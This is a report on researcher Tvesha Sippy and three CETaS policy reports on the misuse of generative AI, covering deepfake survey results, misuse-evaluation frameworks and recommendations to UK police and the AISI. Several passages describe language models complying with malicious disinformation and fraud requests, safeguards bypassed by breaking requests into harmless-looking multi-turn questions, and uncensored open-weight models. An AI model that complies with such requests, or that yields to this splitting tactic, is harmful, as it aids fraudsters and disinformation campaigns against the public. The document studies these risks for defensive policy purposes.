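# Tvesha Sippy's policy recommendations for UK security bodies on generative AI misuse

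## Who is Tvesha Sippy, and which recommendations carry her name?

Tvesha Sippy is a social researcher who studied policing in India before moving to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national research body for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. There she has worked on online harms and the misuse of AI. In July 2024 she and three co-authors published a briefing through the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which advises UK security bodies. The briefing covers how malicious actors might use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request.

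Sippy is named on only one of three related CETaS publications, the July 2024 briefing. The other two are a broader study of generative AI and national security, published in December 2023, and a study of AI and online crime, published in March 2025. Because the three share some authors and audiences, it is easy to credit them all to any one contributor.

### From Indian policing to online harms

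Sippy came to this work through accountancy and economics. She used to be an Associate at Artha Global, a policy organisation whose staff page, *Tvesha Sippy*, lists chartered accountancy, a job in Ernst and Young's transfer pricing team and a postgraduate degree in economics. She then joined the IDFC Institute, an Indian think tank, to research India's criminal justice system.

Much of that research involved asking police officers about their jobs. Between March and July 2019, the institute and its partners ran two surveys of deputy superintendents in the state of Madhya Pradesh about their foundation training. According to IDFC Institute's *Police Training and Motivation Perception Study*, the recommendations later contributed to changes at the state's police academy. Sippy is one of eight people named on the title page of the full results, the *Police Training and Motivation Perception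 Survey Report* by Kapoor, Hawken and colleagues. She also worked on *Internal Communications, Motivation, and Agency in the Police Force* by Kapoor, Sinha and colleagues (2021), a study of constables on COVID-19 duty. In *Don't just blame India's courts*, an article for the news site ThePrint, Vedavalli and Sippy attributed part of the backlog of criminal cases to unfilled police posts, inhumane hours and a lack of investigative training.

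Sippy's work was moving towards technology by January 2023, when she, Hembram and colleagues released the working paper *Institutional responses to digital harms*. The paper examined how public and private institutions in India respond to gender-based violence committed through technology.

At the Turing she joined the Public Policy Programme, a different part of the institute from CETaS, where her first subject was close to that of her previous work. For *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024), with Sippy as third author, surveyed 1,992 UK adults in June 2023. Men and women saw harmful content at roughly similar rates, but women were at higher risk of misogyny, cyberstalking and cyberflashing. 23% of women felt comfortable expressing political views online, compared with 40% of men.

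Sippy then worked on generative AI, contributing to the method, the investigation and the data for *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024). The team took the position of someone who wants to run a disinformation campaign in a UK election. They split the campaign into four stages (fake news articles, fake social media accounts, posts from those accounts, and replies to the posts) and gave 2,200 malicious prompts to 13 language models. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections, which suggests a crude topic filter more than recognition of bad intent. In separate experiments, readers failed more than half the time to distinguish human writing from the output of most models released since 2022. The models tested are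 now old, the earliest being GPT-2 from 2019, so the results are better read as a lower bound than as a current measurement. The final version appeared in *PLoS ONE* in March 2025.

That study measured both what the models would produce and how people responded to it. This is a form of sociotechnical evaluation, which considers who uses an AI system, how, and in what setting, as well as what the model can do. The July 2024 CETaS briefing argues for the same approach.

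### The three CETaS reports and their authors

CETaS's stated mission is to inform UK security policy through research. Its readers are mostly officials in national security and law enforcement, and it has no power over the bodies it writes for. It is still active. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* covered its annual showcase in London, which opened with a discussion of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

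This report refers repeatedly to four sets of public bodies. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the UK government, which announced it around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute, also AISI, on 14 February 2025. The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime. The Home Office is the department in charge of policing and domestic security policy. The intelligence agencies are MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, though CETaS authors tend to address a "national security community" rather than a specific agency.

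*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), the first and longest of the three reports, draws on interviews with more than 50 experts in government, universities, industry and civil society. The briefing that Sippy co-wrote, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), is narrower and combines published literature with the views of government practitioners. The last, CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), was a four-month joint project with Lancaster University.

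| Date | Report | Named authors | Subject | Bodies addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 December 2023 | *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* | Ardi Janjeva, Alexander Harris, Sarah Mercer, Alexander Kasprzyk, Anna Gausen | Risks and uses of generative AI in national security | AISI, NCA, Home Office, Counter Terrorism Policing, National Cyber Security Centre, Cabinet Office, Ofcom, Electoral Commission |
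| 30 July 2024 | *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* | Ardi Janjeva, Sarah Mercer, **Tvesha Sippy**, Anna Gausen | Malicious code, radicalisation, weapon instruction and attack planning | National security and law enforcement bodies in general |
| 31 March 2025 | *AI and Serious Online Crime* | Joe Burton, Ardi Janjeva, Simon Mosely, "Alice" | Criminal use of AI and the police response | NCA, AISI, Home Office |

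The last row needs some explanation. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* names only Burton, the university's professor of international security, as lead author and Janjeva as another author. In April 2025 the technology news site The Stack counted four authors. The bibliography of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a paper on how cybercriminals take up AI tools, lists the other two as Simon Mosely (the spelling comes from that list alone) and an Alice with no surname. The omission could be a mistake, or it could be deliberate, since people who work in security sometimes appear in print without a full surname, and the December 2023 report thanks a "David C" and a "Robert C". Either way, these names account for all four authors, and Sippy is not among them.

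So the best-known proposal of the set, an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCA, is not hers. It should not be credited to the Turing as an institution either, despite headlines such as UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*. The 2023 report carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of the Turing or any other organisation, and it seems sensible to read the later reports the same way.

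Even within the 2024 briefing, her individual contribution is hard to identify. The Turing's record lists her third of four authors, while CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, an article from a UK centre for research on security threats, cites the same briefing with her name last. Neither order is much of a guide to who wrote what. Her earlier work would suit the material on radicalisation better than that on malicious code, but that is a guess, and everything in the briefing is best treated as the joint position of all four.

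The three reports are still worth reading together because they share contributors and a line of argument. Janjeva, a senior research associate at CETaS, worked on all of them, and Mercer and Gausen worked on the first two. The 2023 report called for AISI to look beyond the abilities of individual models when judging their risks. The 2024 briefing applied that idea to particular kinds of malicious actor, and the 2025 report proposed that police intelligence about real offenders should inform the tests. CETaS, and Janjeva in particular, provided the continuity, while Sippy contributed to one stage of the work.

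### The 2024 deepfake survey

The UK study of AI misuse that Sippy led is a survey about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video generated or altered with AI so that they pass as real. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports survey responses collected between 31 May and 5 June 2024, about a month before the UK general election. Sippy is the first author and the contact for correspondence, and her co-authors are Florence Enock, Jonathan Bright and Helen Margetts.

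They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 1,403 adults passed the data-quality checks. Each received £1.05 for a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education, as 55.7% of respondents had a degree-level qualification, well above the share among UK adults. People who sign up to answer questionnaires online probably also spend more time online than average, which is another reason for some caution about calling the sample "nationally representative".

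Respondents said whether they had personally come across six kinds of deepfake.

| Kind of deepfake | Had encountered it |
| --- | --- |
| Entertainers, influencers and other celebrities | 50.2% |
| Made for entertainment or education | 49.3% |
| Politicians | 34.1% |
| Pornographic, made without consent | 18.8% |
| Other potentially harmful, such as health misinformation | 15.8% |
| Faked identity for fraud or scams | 9.0% |

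The paper's headline figure, that 15% of people on average report exposure to harmful deepfakes, is the mean of the bottom three rows. It is easy to misread as the share of people who had seen at least one harmful kind. That share is between 18.8% and 43.6%, and would reach the upper figure only if nobody had seen more than one kind.

People can also misremember what they have seen, so the team tested for false recall. They showed respondents descriptions of six political deepfakes that had circulated, including fake audio of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff, and five that the researchers had made up, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% of people claimed to have seen each real deepfake and 3.5% claimed to have seen each invented one. The difference, given in the paper as 5.7% after rounding, is an estimate of true recall. More than a third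 of the claimed sightings of real deepfakes therefore seem to be false memories.

The six general categories in the table had no such check. Errors there could run in either direction, because viewers would never report a deepfake they took for genuine. Only 17.4% of respondents felt confident they could spot a deepfake, and 66.1% were unsure.

Far fewer respondents reported making deepfakes than being exposed to them. About 114 people, or 8.1% of respondents, said they had made one. The question covered any purpose, including swapping a friend's face into a film clip, so this figure is not a rate of misuse. A survey like this one could not easily measure that rate, because someone who had made sexual images of an acquaintance would have strong reason to answer no.

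Of the respondents, 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Concern about specific consequences ranged from 87.4% for effects on elections to 94.3% for additions to online child sexual abuse material, a range too narrow to help set priorities. Answers about personal risk varied more. More people feared being targeted by deepfake fraud (60.7%) than by deepfake pornography (26.1%), although fraud was the harmful kind they had encountered least often and pornography the one they had encountered most. Women were significantly more fearful than men of every harmful kind, while men reported more exposure to most kinds of deepfake.

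These findings are useful evidence about what the public notices and worries about, but weak evidence about offenders. The survey cannot show how many criminals use generative AI or which tools they choose. It also has no data on uplift, security researchers' term for the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with other tools. The survey left out under-18s, a group that Sippy and colleagues single out for further study because teenagers are known targets of sexual deepfakes.

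Asked what social media platforms should do about harmful deepfakes, 87.3% of respondents wanted bans or suspensions for the users behind them, and 82.4% wanted easier ways to report such material and have it removed. Fewer than 1% thought platforms should do nothing. Among broader measures, 72.1% chose strict laws against making and distributing harmful deepfakes, 71.8% chose bans for platforms that host them, and 69.3% chose more teaching about deepfakes in schools. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked, and no option came with a downside, so these figures measure approval more than priority.

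Sippy and colleagues' recommendations are close to those answers. They call for media literacy programmes and better enforcement of the law. They particularly stress the need for a reliable way to get content taken down, because some victims do not want to go through criminal proceedings. Most of this is work for platforms, regulators and legislators. The survey option most relevant to the security bodies was more training for law enforcement in investigating non-consensual deepfakes, which 69.1% of respondents supported. None of the options named the NCA or AISI.

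## How did the 2023 and 2024 reports want misuse to be assessed?

Janjeva and colleagues finished the first report just as the government was setting up AISI in November 2023, and part of it advises the new institute on what to test. They held interviews from June to September that year, choosing the first participants for their expertise and finding others through them. This is a sensible way into a closed field, but it tends to bring in people who already know each other. Much of the material on radicalisation came from an October workshop on language models and terrorism. The researchers acknowledge that they had no dedicated legal expertise, which matters because several of their recommendations concern the law.

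The reports were fairly calm overall, judging that generative AI mostly makes existing threats faster and larger and seldom creates new ones. Interviewees raised disinformation more than any other risk, but agreement that AI had made offenders more capable was clearest for fraud. The reports also noted that errors do less harm to attackers than to defenders. A fraudster whose AI-written message fails loses almost nothing, while an agency that relies on a faulty AI output could suffer a serious security breach.

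### Harm without an attacker

Janjeva and colleagues argued that security agencies would miss much of the risk if they looked only for adversaries, as they are used to doing, because well-meaning people can also do damage by using AI where it is unsuitable. They called this "improper AI adoption", and many interviewees considered it a bigger threat than hostile actors. The examples include AI-written foraging guides that misidentified deadly mushrooms, and companies whose managers lose track of the code that AI writes for them. The gravest example is the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 postmasters were prosecuted over 14 years for theft and false accounting, mainly on the evidence of a flawed computer system. The scandal did not involve AI, so it illustrates misplaced trust in software but is not evidence about generative AI.

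Most interviewees saw too little evidence to say whether deliberate misuse by hostile states or by lone individuals posed the greater risk. The report suggested that powerful language models might add more to the capabilities of non-state actors, because such models had previously been out of their reach.

### The 2023 recommendations

Most of the recommendations name a body and give it a task, so it is possible to check later whether anyone acted on them.

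| Addressed to | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| AISI | Evaluate AI systems in several layers, including how people govern and apply them. Create a central register of model and system cards, the documents in which developers describe their systems, for all departments to consult |
| Home Office and Counter Terrorism Policing | Commission research into terrorist uses of generative AI, including the stages of radicalisation and recruitment where it might help |
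| Home Office | Clarify the legal status of models trained on child sexual abuse material, and of people who exchange them |
| Law enforcement, led by the NCA | Work with INTERPOL on a database of models used to generate such material |
| National Cyber Security Centre and Cabinet Office | Write guidance on safe use across government, matched to users' skill |
| Electoral Commission and Ofcom | Develop rules for political parties' use of generative AI before the next general election |
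| National security community | Support joint work by industry and universities on voice cloning, including ways to measure how convincing a cloned voice is |

A further recommendation, on biological and chemical weapons, is that the monitoring planned for a National Biosurveillance Network should cover generative AI. This recommendation has no lead body.

A separate set of recommendations covers the agencies' own use of generative AI. Software for intelligence analysts should carry explicit warnings about accuracy, because fluent writing makes people trust a model too much. The agencies should also work out how language models fit with warrants. When a warrant expires, an agency has to delete the information it collected, which is fairly easy in a database but much harder once a model has trained on it. The recommendations therefore include funding research into "machine unlearning", which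 tries to remove the influence of particular training examples.

The recommendations were stricter about autonomous agents, AI systems that plan and take actions with little human control. An agency that commissions one should keep a human in the loop, record what the agent does and decides, show warnings at every stage, and document the worst it could do. That last requirement is a form of misuse assessment applied to the government's own tools.

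### Three layers of evaluation

The advice to AISI is based on a three-layer framework that Janjeva and colleagues took from an October 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. The capability layer covers what a system can produce. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system or come across its output, and the systemic layer covers the surrounding conditions, such as how easily people can get the system. To show how this would work, the 2023 authors proposed 16 tests for election disinformation.

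| Layer | Tests | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 7 | Can the system produce many versions of one false story, or tailor a message to a particular group? |
| Human interaction | 3 | Does the content deceive or persuade people? How much does its quality depend on a skilled operator? |
| Systemic | 6 | How far do people trust the media? How common is synthetic content? How close is the election likely to be? |

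The extra layers of assessment cover constraints that capability tests miss. For example, the proposed test of dependence on an operator measures how much the content improves with each exchange. If a model writes good propaganda only after a skilled person has guided it through several drafts, a capability test would record the final quality but miss that the operation would be hard to scale up. Capability tests also miss the difficulty of distribution. One government interviewee argued that a state does not need generative AI for a disinformation campaign, because the hard part is getting the material in front of the right people.

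The framework was a proposal, with the tests to be put into practice in future work. It had no rule for combining 16 results into one judgement of risk. Several of the systemic measures are facts about a country, so AISI could not establish them by testing a model before its release.

Few evaluations went beyond the first layer. In the article that cites the 2024 briefing, CREST reports that 85.6% of evaluations covered model capabilities, 5.3% human interaction and 9.1% systemic impact. The article dates from around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and gives no source for these figures. They probably come from the Weidinger paper, which the article cites for the layers. If so, they describe the field in 2023. The percentages also count every evaluation equally, though one good study of human users may be worth dozens of automated tests.

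### The 2024 briefing's three domains

The July 2024 briefing, which Sippy co-wrote, applies this approach to malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. According to its abstract, Janjeva and colleagues considered how ready malicious actors were to adopt generative AI, whereas earlier studies had focused on the technology. They then tried to forecast inflection points, where the risk would begin to rise sharply rather than gradually. CREST lists these points by domain and notes that a technical breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new application could each produce one. The abstract only outlines adoption and barriers, but the 2023 report and a June 2024 paper on malicious software, both CETaS publications that Sippy did not write, cover them.

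Mercer and Watson (2024) found in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* that hackers were mostly using language models as coding assistants. Microsoft had described five known groups that used the models to write or refine scripts. More ambitious uses were difficult because models could not find and exploit software weaknesses by themselves, had seen few examples of the best malicious code, and planned too poorly to balance stealth against function. Mercer and Watson also saw no noticeable rise in novel malware since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. That is weak evidence of low use, since AI help with existing malware need not produce anything novel, and 75% of the intrusions detected in the previous year involved no malware.

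CREST's list of inflection points for malicious code includes AI systems that write sophisticated malware autonomously, work together in malicious teams, or use advanced programming tools. The barriers that Mercer and Watson described in 2024 no longer hold for the strongest models, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

In late 2023, extremists were experimenting with generative AI, mainly to make propaganda images and posters, but Janjeva and colleagues saw limited evidence of wide adoption. People usually radicalise through someone they trust, and the researchers doubted that the chatbots of the time had the empathy or humour to replace that person. A workshop participant thought that jihadists would hesitate to let a machine write their messages because they value authenticity, while the extreme right would care less about who had written them. The inflection points here are models becoming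 more socially aware and persuasive, and getting better at retrieval, which lets them look up material and tailor their replies to an individual.

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows how the three layers might apply to radicalisation. Chail broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and received a nine-year sentence in October 2023. He had previously exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, and Sarai had encouraged him. A capability test would check whether the app endorses violence when a user raises it. A human interaction test would examine the effect of thousands of affectionate messages on someone who already has a plan. A University of Surrey study had found that Replika tends to accentuate users' existing negative feelings. A systemic assessment would include estimating how many isolated people use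 such apps. The evidence does not show whether Chail would have broken in without the chatbot.

Practical barriers were highest for biological and chemical weapons. Janjeva and colleagues worried that chatbots could gather information that is public but hard to find. But a novice might not know what to ask or how to judge the answer, and would still lack laboratory skills. The barriers to fraud are lower because much of the work is writing fluently. For weapons and attack planning, CREST lists AI that adapts better to context, connects to specialised AI tools, or works with automated targeting systems.

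Wider social changes, such as growing dependence on AI and decentralised training that escapes central oversight, could add to all these risks. Many of the changes are also useful. A more socially aware model, for example, would help marketers and charity fundraisers. A bigger problem is that the inflection points have no thresholds, at least in CREST's summary, so an agency watching for "improved" persuasiveness would not know how much improvement should worry it.

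### What the briefing asked of security bodies

In their abstract, Janjeva and colleagues urge national security and law enforcement bodies, in broad terms, to understand how malicious actors' methods may change with generative AI, and to monitor and address threats as they emerge. In practice, according to CREST, this means "intelligence-led assessments" of those actors' tradecraft and operations, to complement capability tests. For example, if police found that fraudsters mainly used a model for translation, testers could measure how convincing its translations are instead of guessing at more unusual uses.

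This is a good idea with two difficulties. Much of the relevant intelligence is secret and therefore hard to share with the companies that build the models. It also describes what offenders have already done, whereas an inflection point is in the future, so testers would still need to try things that no offender has attempted. The requests are less specific than those of 2023. The March 2025 report turned the idea into proposals for a crime database and a police taskforce.

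### Hall's objection

Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews the UK's terrorism laws for the government and Parliament, took up the same subject in July 2025. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, states that terrorists will exploit generative AI. He also writes that "some will say, plausibly" that without evidence of a gap in the law, there is no basis for extending it to theoretical uses, and he adds that the absence of AI-enabled attacks could suggest the issue is overblown. This is a narrower argument than the dismissal of the threat suggested by the headline of Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*.

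Hall found that existing law deals well with attack planning. Using AI with the intent to commit a terrorist attack is already an offence, and possessing information designed to help terrorists can be one even without that intent. Radicalisation by chatbot is harder to address because nobody publishes anything to another human being in a private conversation with a machine, so terrorism law rarely applies, however extreme the content. Hall knew of no chatbot designed for this purpose, and the only case he considered close was Chail's. He still saw a possible benefit in acting early, and suggested considering an offence of making programs specifically designed to stir up hatred.

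This argument has limited force against the CETaS reports. Although thin evidence is a good reason not to create new crimes, it is a poor reason not to gather more, and the 2023 report had asked the Home Office and Counter Terrorism Policing to commission research for that purpose. Hall was also writing only about terrorism, while hackers and fraudsters were already using the tools. On terrorists themselves, he largely agreed with the reports. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting "incremental rather than dramatic" gains, with more benefit for lone attackers than for organised groups. His argument does bear on priorities, because a security body with a fixed budget has to justify watching for something that has not happened. He chose the digital side of terrorism as the theme of his final annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026).

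### Evidence since 2025, and the problem of uplift

Later work on terrorism supports a cautious reading. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, reported that extremists had used AI to translate manifestos, make propaganda images and disguise content from moderators, but that most uses were still exploratory. A May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism published at West Point, accepted that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but found limited evidence that the nature of terrorism had fundamentally changed.

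CREST's *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, which discusses Hall's report, describes AI as starting to alter extremists' methods directly, though the full effects may take years to observe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argued that a lack of expertise has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, and relayed warnings from people who work to prevent extremism that the most advanced models are beginning to close that expertise gap. These warnings are compatible with the CTC Sentinel finding, since a model could offer serious help before any terrorist uses it.

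Researchers cannot measure that help from records of past attacks, so they try to measure uplift directly. The simplest design compares how two groups perform the same task, one using an AI system and the other using ordinary tools such as a search engine. Early demonstrations often lacked such a comparison. The 2023 report cites an MIT exercise in which students without scientific training obtained worrying information about pathogens from chatbots within an hour, but describes no comparison group. By 2025, according to Computer Weekly, the first International AI Safety Report had found that new models could write technical guides surpassing PhD-level expertise in this area, but their practical use to novices, a question for the human interaction layer rather than the capability layer, remained uncertain.

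Cybersecurity researchers independently reached a similar position. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises treating a model's success on a test challenge as direct evidence of danger. A Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), organises testing around the stages of real attacks. It also treats greater scale and speed as a separate kind of uplift, which would be missed by testing only whether a model can do a task once.

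The 43 online abuse specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) were also mainly concerned about scale and speed. They thought that generative AI strengthens defenders as well. These are expert opinions rather than measurements. An uplift study that looks only at attackers therefore misses the gains to defenders, which security bodies need to know to judge the net effect.

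*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, much as the 2024 briefing did. It adds that the actor may be the model itself, and cites a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which strong capabilities and a loss of control made each other worse. The briefing's inflection points did include autonomous malware and AI systems working in teams, but much of its method depends on studying the preferences and habits of human offenders, which is little help in assessing a model that acts without a human offender.

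## What did the 2025 report ask police and the National Crime Agency to do?

*AI and Serious Online Crime*, the third CETaS report, is about policing rather than testing models. According to Lancaster University, Joe Burton, Ardi Janjeva and their two co-authors consulted and interviewed people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. The university lists the report as commissioned, externally funded and not peer reviewed. Such interviews are good evidence of what officials worry about, but weaker evidence of how much crime there is.

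### Was criminal use accelerating?

Criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage in March 2025, but CETaS described widespread evidence of "a substantial acceleration", particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. AI lets criminal groups automate their work, reach more victims and exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In one case, an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, Lawal and Jones describe a workshop that CETaS helped to run that month, where participants were told of 3,512 abuse images collected from a single dark web forum. About 90% were realistic enough to fall under the same law as real ones.

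Later police figures on fraud are consistent with this. City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, received 193 reports in 2024–25 in which victims identified AI as a factor, and 956 the following year. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. It is hard to say how much of the increase is real, because the count depends on victims noticing AI. They miss the best fakes, and they probably suspect AI more often now that they hear more about it. The reported losses are also still small compared with the annual cost of romance fraud alone, which Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) put at £106 million in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*.

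Evidence on hacking is less supportive. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, draws on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers found that AI was spreading in bot farming, approach emails and social frauds, which fits the CETaS list, but had changed technical cybercrime little. Low-skilled offenders gained little from AI coding tools because they could already use ready-made scripts. The Stack lists ransomware and denial-of-service attacks among the growing uses that worried the CETaS team, but the forum evidence gives less reason for alarm about those. However, the study excludes serious organised crime groups, the NCA's main concern, and dates from March 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

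Burton's team also judged that UK law enforcement was "not adequately equipped to prevent, disrupt or investigate AI-enabled crime". Connor Jones, writing for The Register, quotes two anonymous academics from the interviews, one of whom saw an "enormous gap" between the police's technical capability and the problem. Two opinions are weak support for such a broad judgement, though the team also pointed to a shortage of skills and gaps in regulation.

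### The taskforce

The report's central proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit. The Home Office would fund the taskforce, which UKAuthority describes as a single point of contact. Police forces would send it data, and its staff would use this to work out which AI tools criminals use, how they use them and where the methods are spreading. The taskforce would also work with industry and the national security agencies to make it harder for criminals to adopt AI.

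Part of that job is to map the "bottlenecks" in criminal adoption, the steps that stop a scheme from growing. These may have little to do with AI. The forum researchers note that many cybercrime businesses struggle to automate dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out. If a gang can write a million convincing messages but has only a few bank accounts to receive the money, closing those accounts will hurt it more than making a chatbot better at refusing its requests.

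Putting the taskforce in a cybercrime unit is understandable, since the technical staff are there. It is also slightly awkward, because most of the crimes in the main finding are frauds or sexual offences rather than hacking, and City of London Police already lead on fraud. The taskforce would have to work with the teams responsible for those crimes from the start.

Some press coverage wrongly implied that the NCA had until 2030 to set up the taskforce. Jones wrote that CETaS had advised the agency to establish it "within the next five years", and Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* repeated this. In the abstract, five years is the period over which police and security agencies should prepare for new threats, and the response "should start with" the taskforce.

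### The other recommendations

**Logging and a central database.** Police forces would systematically record the AI tools that offenders misuse, and the taskforce would keep the records in one database. This proposal is wider than the 2023 one for a database with INTERPOL, which covered only models used to generate child sexual abuse material. It would fill a gap in current records. Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely specify which model an offender used or how its safeguards performed.

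The 2025 report recommended that the NCA write regular intelligence assessments of trends in the criminal misuse of AI. AISI would be one reader, because the team wanted the assessments to inform model testing systematically. A fraud assessment by the National Assessment Centre (2026), which produces intelligence assessments for the NCA, shows what they might contain. Its judgements are graded with phrases such as "highly likely", and it finds that criminals use generative AI more to enhance existing frauds than to create new ones. It describes deepfakes, voice cloning and language models in general but names no AI products. It was written to inform the government's fraud strategy and is probably enough for that, but a tester would need more detail.

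The report recommended that AISI treat fraud as an immediate priority in its misuse tests. The stated aim was to minimise models' compliance with criminal requests. This is narrower than measuring uplift, since a model can comply and still give useless advice. Minimising compliance is also hard to do without making models refuse innocent people. Mai and colleagues, who work at AISI, found that models helped more with fraud when the same requests came as a series of harmless-looking questions, for instance from someone preparing a security presentation. This raised scores by an average of 0.86 on a six-point scale of how usable the answers were.

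The report asked police forces to adopt AI faster by buying and using more of it. The taskforce would help expand the use of tools that disrupt criminal networks. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* lists some existing uses, including identifying malicious actors in real time, analysing large amounts of text and countering deepfakes. RUSI's *Police.AI* quotes Stephen Kavanagh, a former INTERPOL executive director, making a similar case for treating data and computing power as strategic assets.

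This recommendation has the most obvious risks to the public. The Stack describes a February 2025 Police Federation report that found little public information about which AI tools forces use and how. Lawal and Jones add that one tool's output can feed into an investigator's decision and later into evidence at trial, so a defendant may find it difficult to trace or challenge an early error. A police force that adopts AI quickly needs to record its own use of AI as well as criminals' use.

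The report recommended better AI training for officers to address the skills shortage. The press accounts do not name a training provider or give a budget. The database depends on this training, because officers who do not recognise a cloned voice will not log it.

The report recommends that UK agencies work more closely with foreign counterparts, so that their methods of deterring, disrupting and pursuing criminal groups are compatible. It also proposes a new working group on AI-enabled crime within Europol's cybercrime taskforce. The UK is outside the EU and cannot set this up alone. The National Assessment Centre judges that most frauds against UK victims probably have an overseas element, which supports the idea. But it places the gangs in West Africa, the Middle East and several parts of Asia as well as Eastern Europe, so a Europol group would help with only some of them.

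### An illustration: a cloned voice

The following invented case shows how the proposals might work together. Its opening is based on a real method described in Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*, in which criminals use a fake "lifestyle survey" call to collect personal details, then clone the victim's voice and set up direct debits over the phone.

1. A retired man answers the survey. A month later he finds a payment he never authorised and reports it. The police force handling the case logs a suspected voice clone, along with the name of the cloning service if officers can find it.
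2. The taskforce adds the entry to its database and finds 40 similar cases from other forces. In a dozen of them, seized laptops show the same cloning service.
3. The NCA includes the pattern in its next assessment, describing how long a recording the criminals need and which security checks they get past.
4. AISI tests that service and others like it. Can a user clone a stranger from a short phone recording? Does the service ask for any proof of consent?
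5. AISI tells the developer what it found. The developer starts requiring the speaker to read out a fresh sentence before the service will copy a voice.

The recommendations cover the first four steps, but the fifth is entirely an inference. The recommendations involve industry in raising barriers to criminal use and aim to make models less compliant, so they seem to imply some contact with developers. However, the summaries from Lancaster University and UKAuthority describe no procedure for passing a police finding to a developer and no duty on the developer to act.

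The process could fail at the start, because the man may not notice a small direct debit or may be too embarrassed to report it. If he does report it, police can now deal with the report fairly quickly. City of London Police used to take an average of 37 days to review a report, decide whether to send it to a force and update the victim, but cut that to five days in the first half of 2026.

Proving that the criminals used AI is harder. City of London Police have received reports from victims who believe that criminals cloned a voice to get past telephone banking checks, but many victims have no evidence of this. The bank may not have kept a recording, and a human impersonator may have made the call. Even a clear recording seldom identifies the software. Officers would need to record how sure they are so that guesses in the database aren't mistaken for facts.

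Sharing the evidence is also difficult because the man's voice is personal data and details from the seized laptops could expose a live investigation. AISI may not need either, since a description of the method would be enough to design a test, but the developer might need account names or sample audio to find the offenders among its customers. The NCA would also have to be able to handle the data, and HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reported problems with the agency's IT capability after inspecting its data exploitation unit.

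A test that covers cloned voices might not exist yet. Mai and colleagues tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, with police and policy experts checking the scenarios. The tests used only text, so they would have missed a cloned voice. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes work on extending such tests to other media, including audio.

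The most useful fix may also come from outside the AI industry. If criminals can defeat a bank's voice check, the bank can stop relying on it without knowing which model they used. So the taskforce's "industry partners" should include banks and phone companies as well as AI developers.

### Open-weight models

The illustration assumes a company that runs its own service and can change it. An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can run or alter a copy on their own computer. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one or close the account of someone who has downloaded it. Burton's team were especially concerned about new Chinese open-weight models with fewer safeguards.

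Mai and colleagues' results show why safeguards matter. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" open-weight versions, retrained to remove their safeguards. These gave answers good enough to use in a fraud without changes 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% across all the models. One was a small version of Meta's Llama and the other came from the French company Mistral, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models, or to large or new ones.

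*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's short summary of the study, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile with that. The two uncensored models made up about one in fifteen of the configurations tested. If each configuration was tested equally often, they gave only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers. The rest came from models whose safeguards nobody had deliberately removed, so developers have more to fix than the summary suggests.

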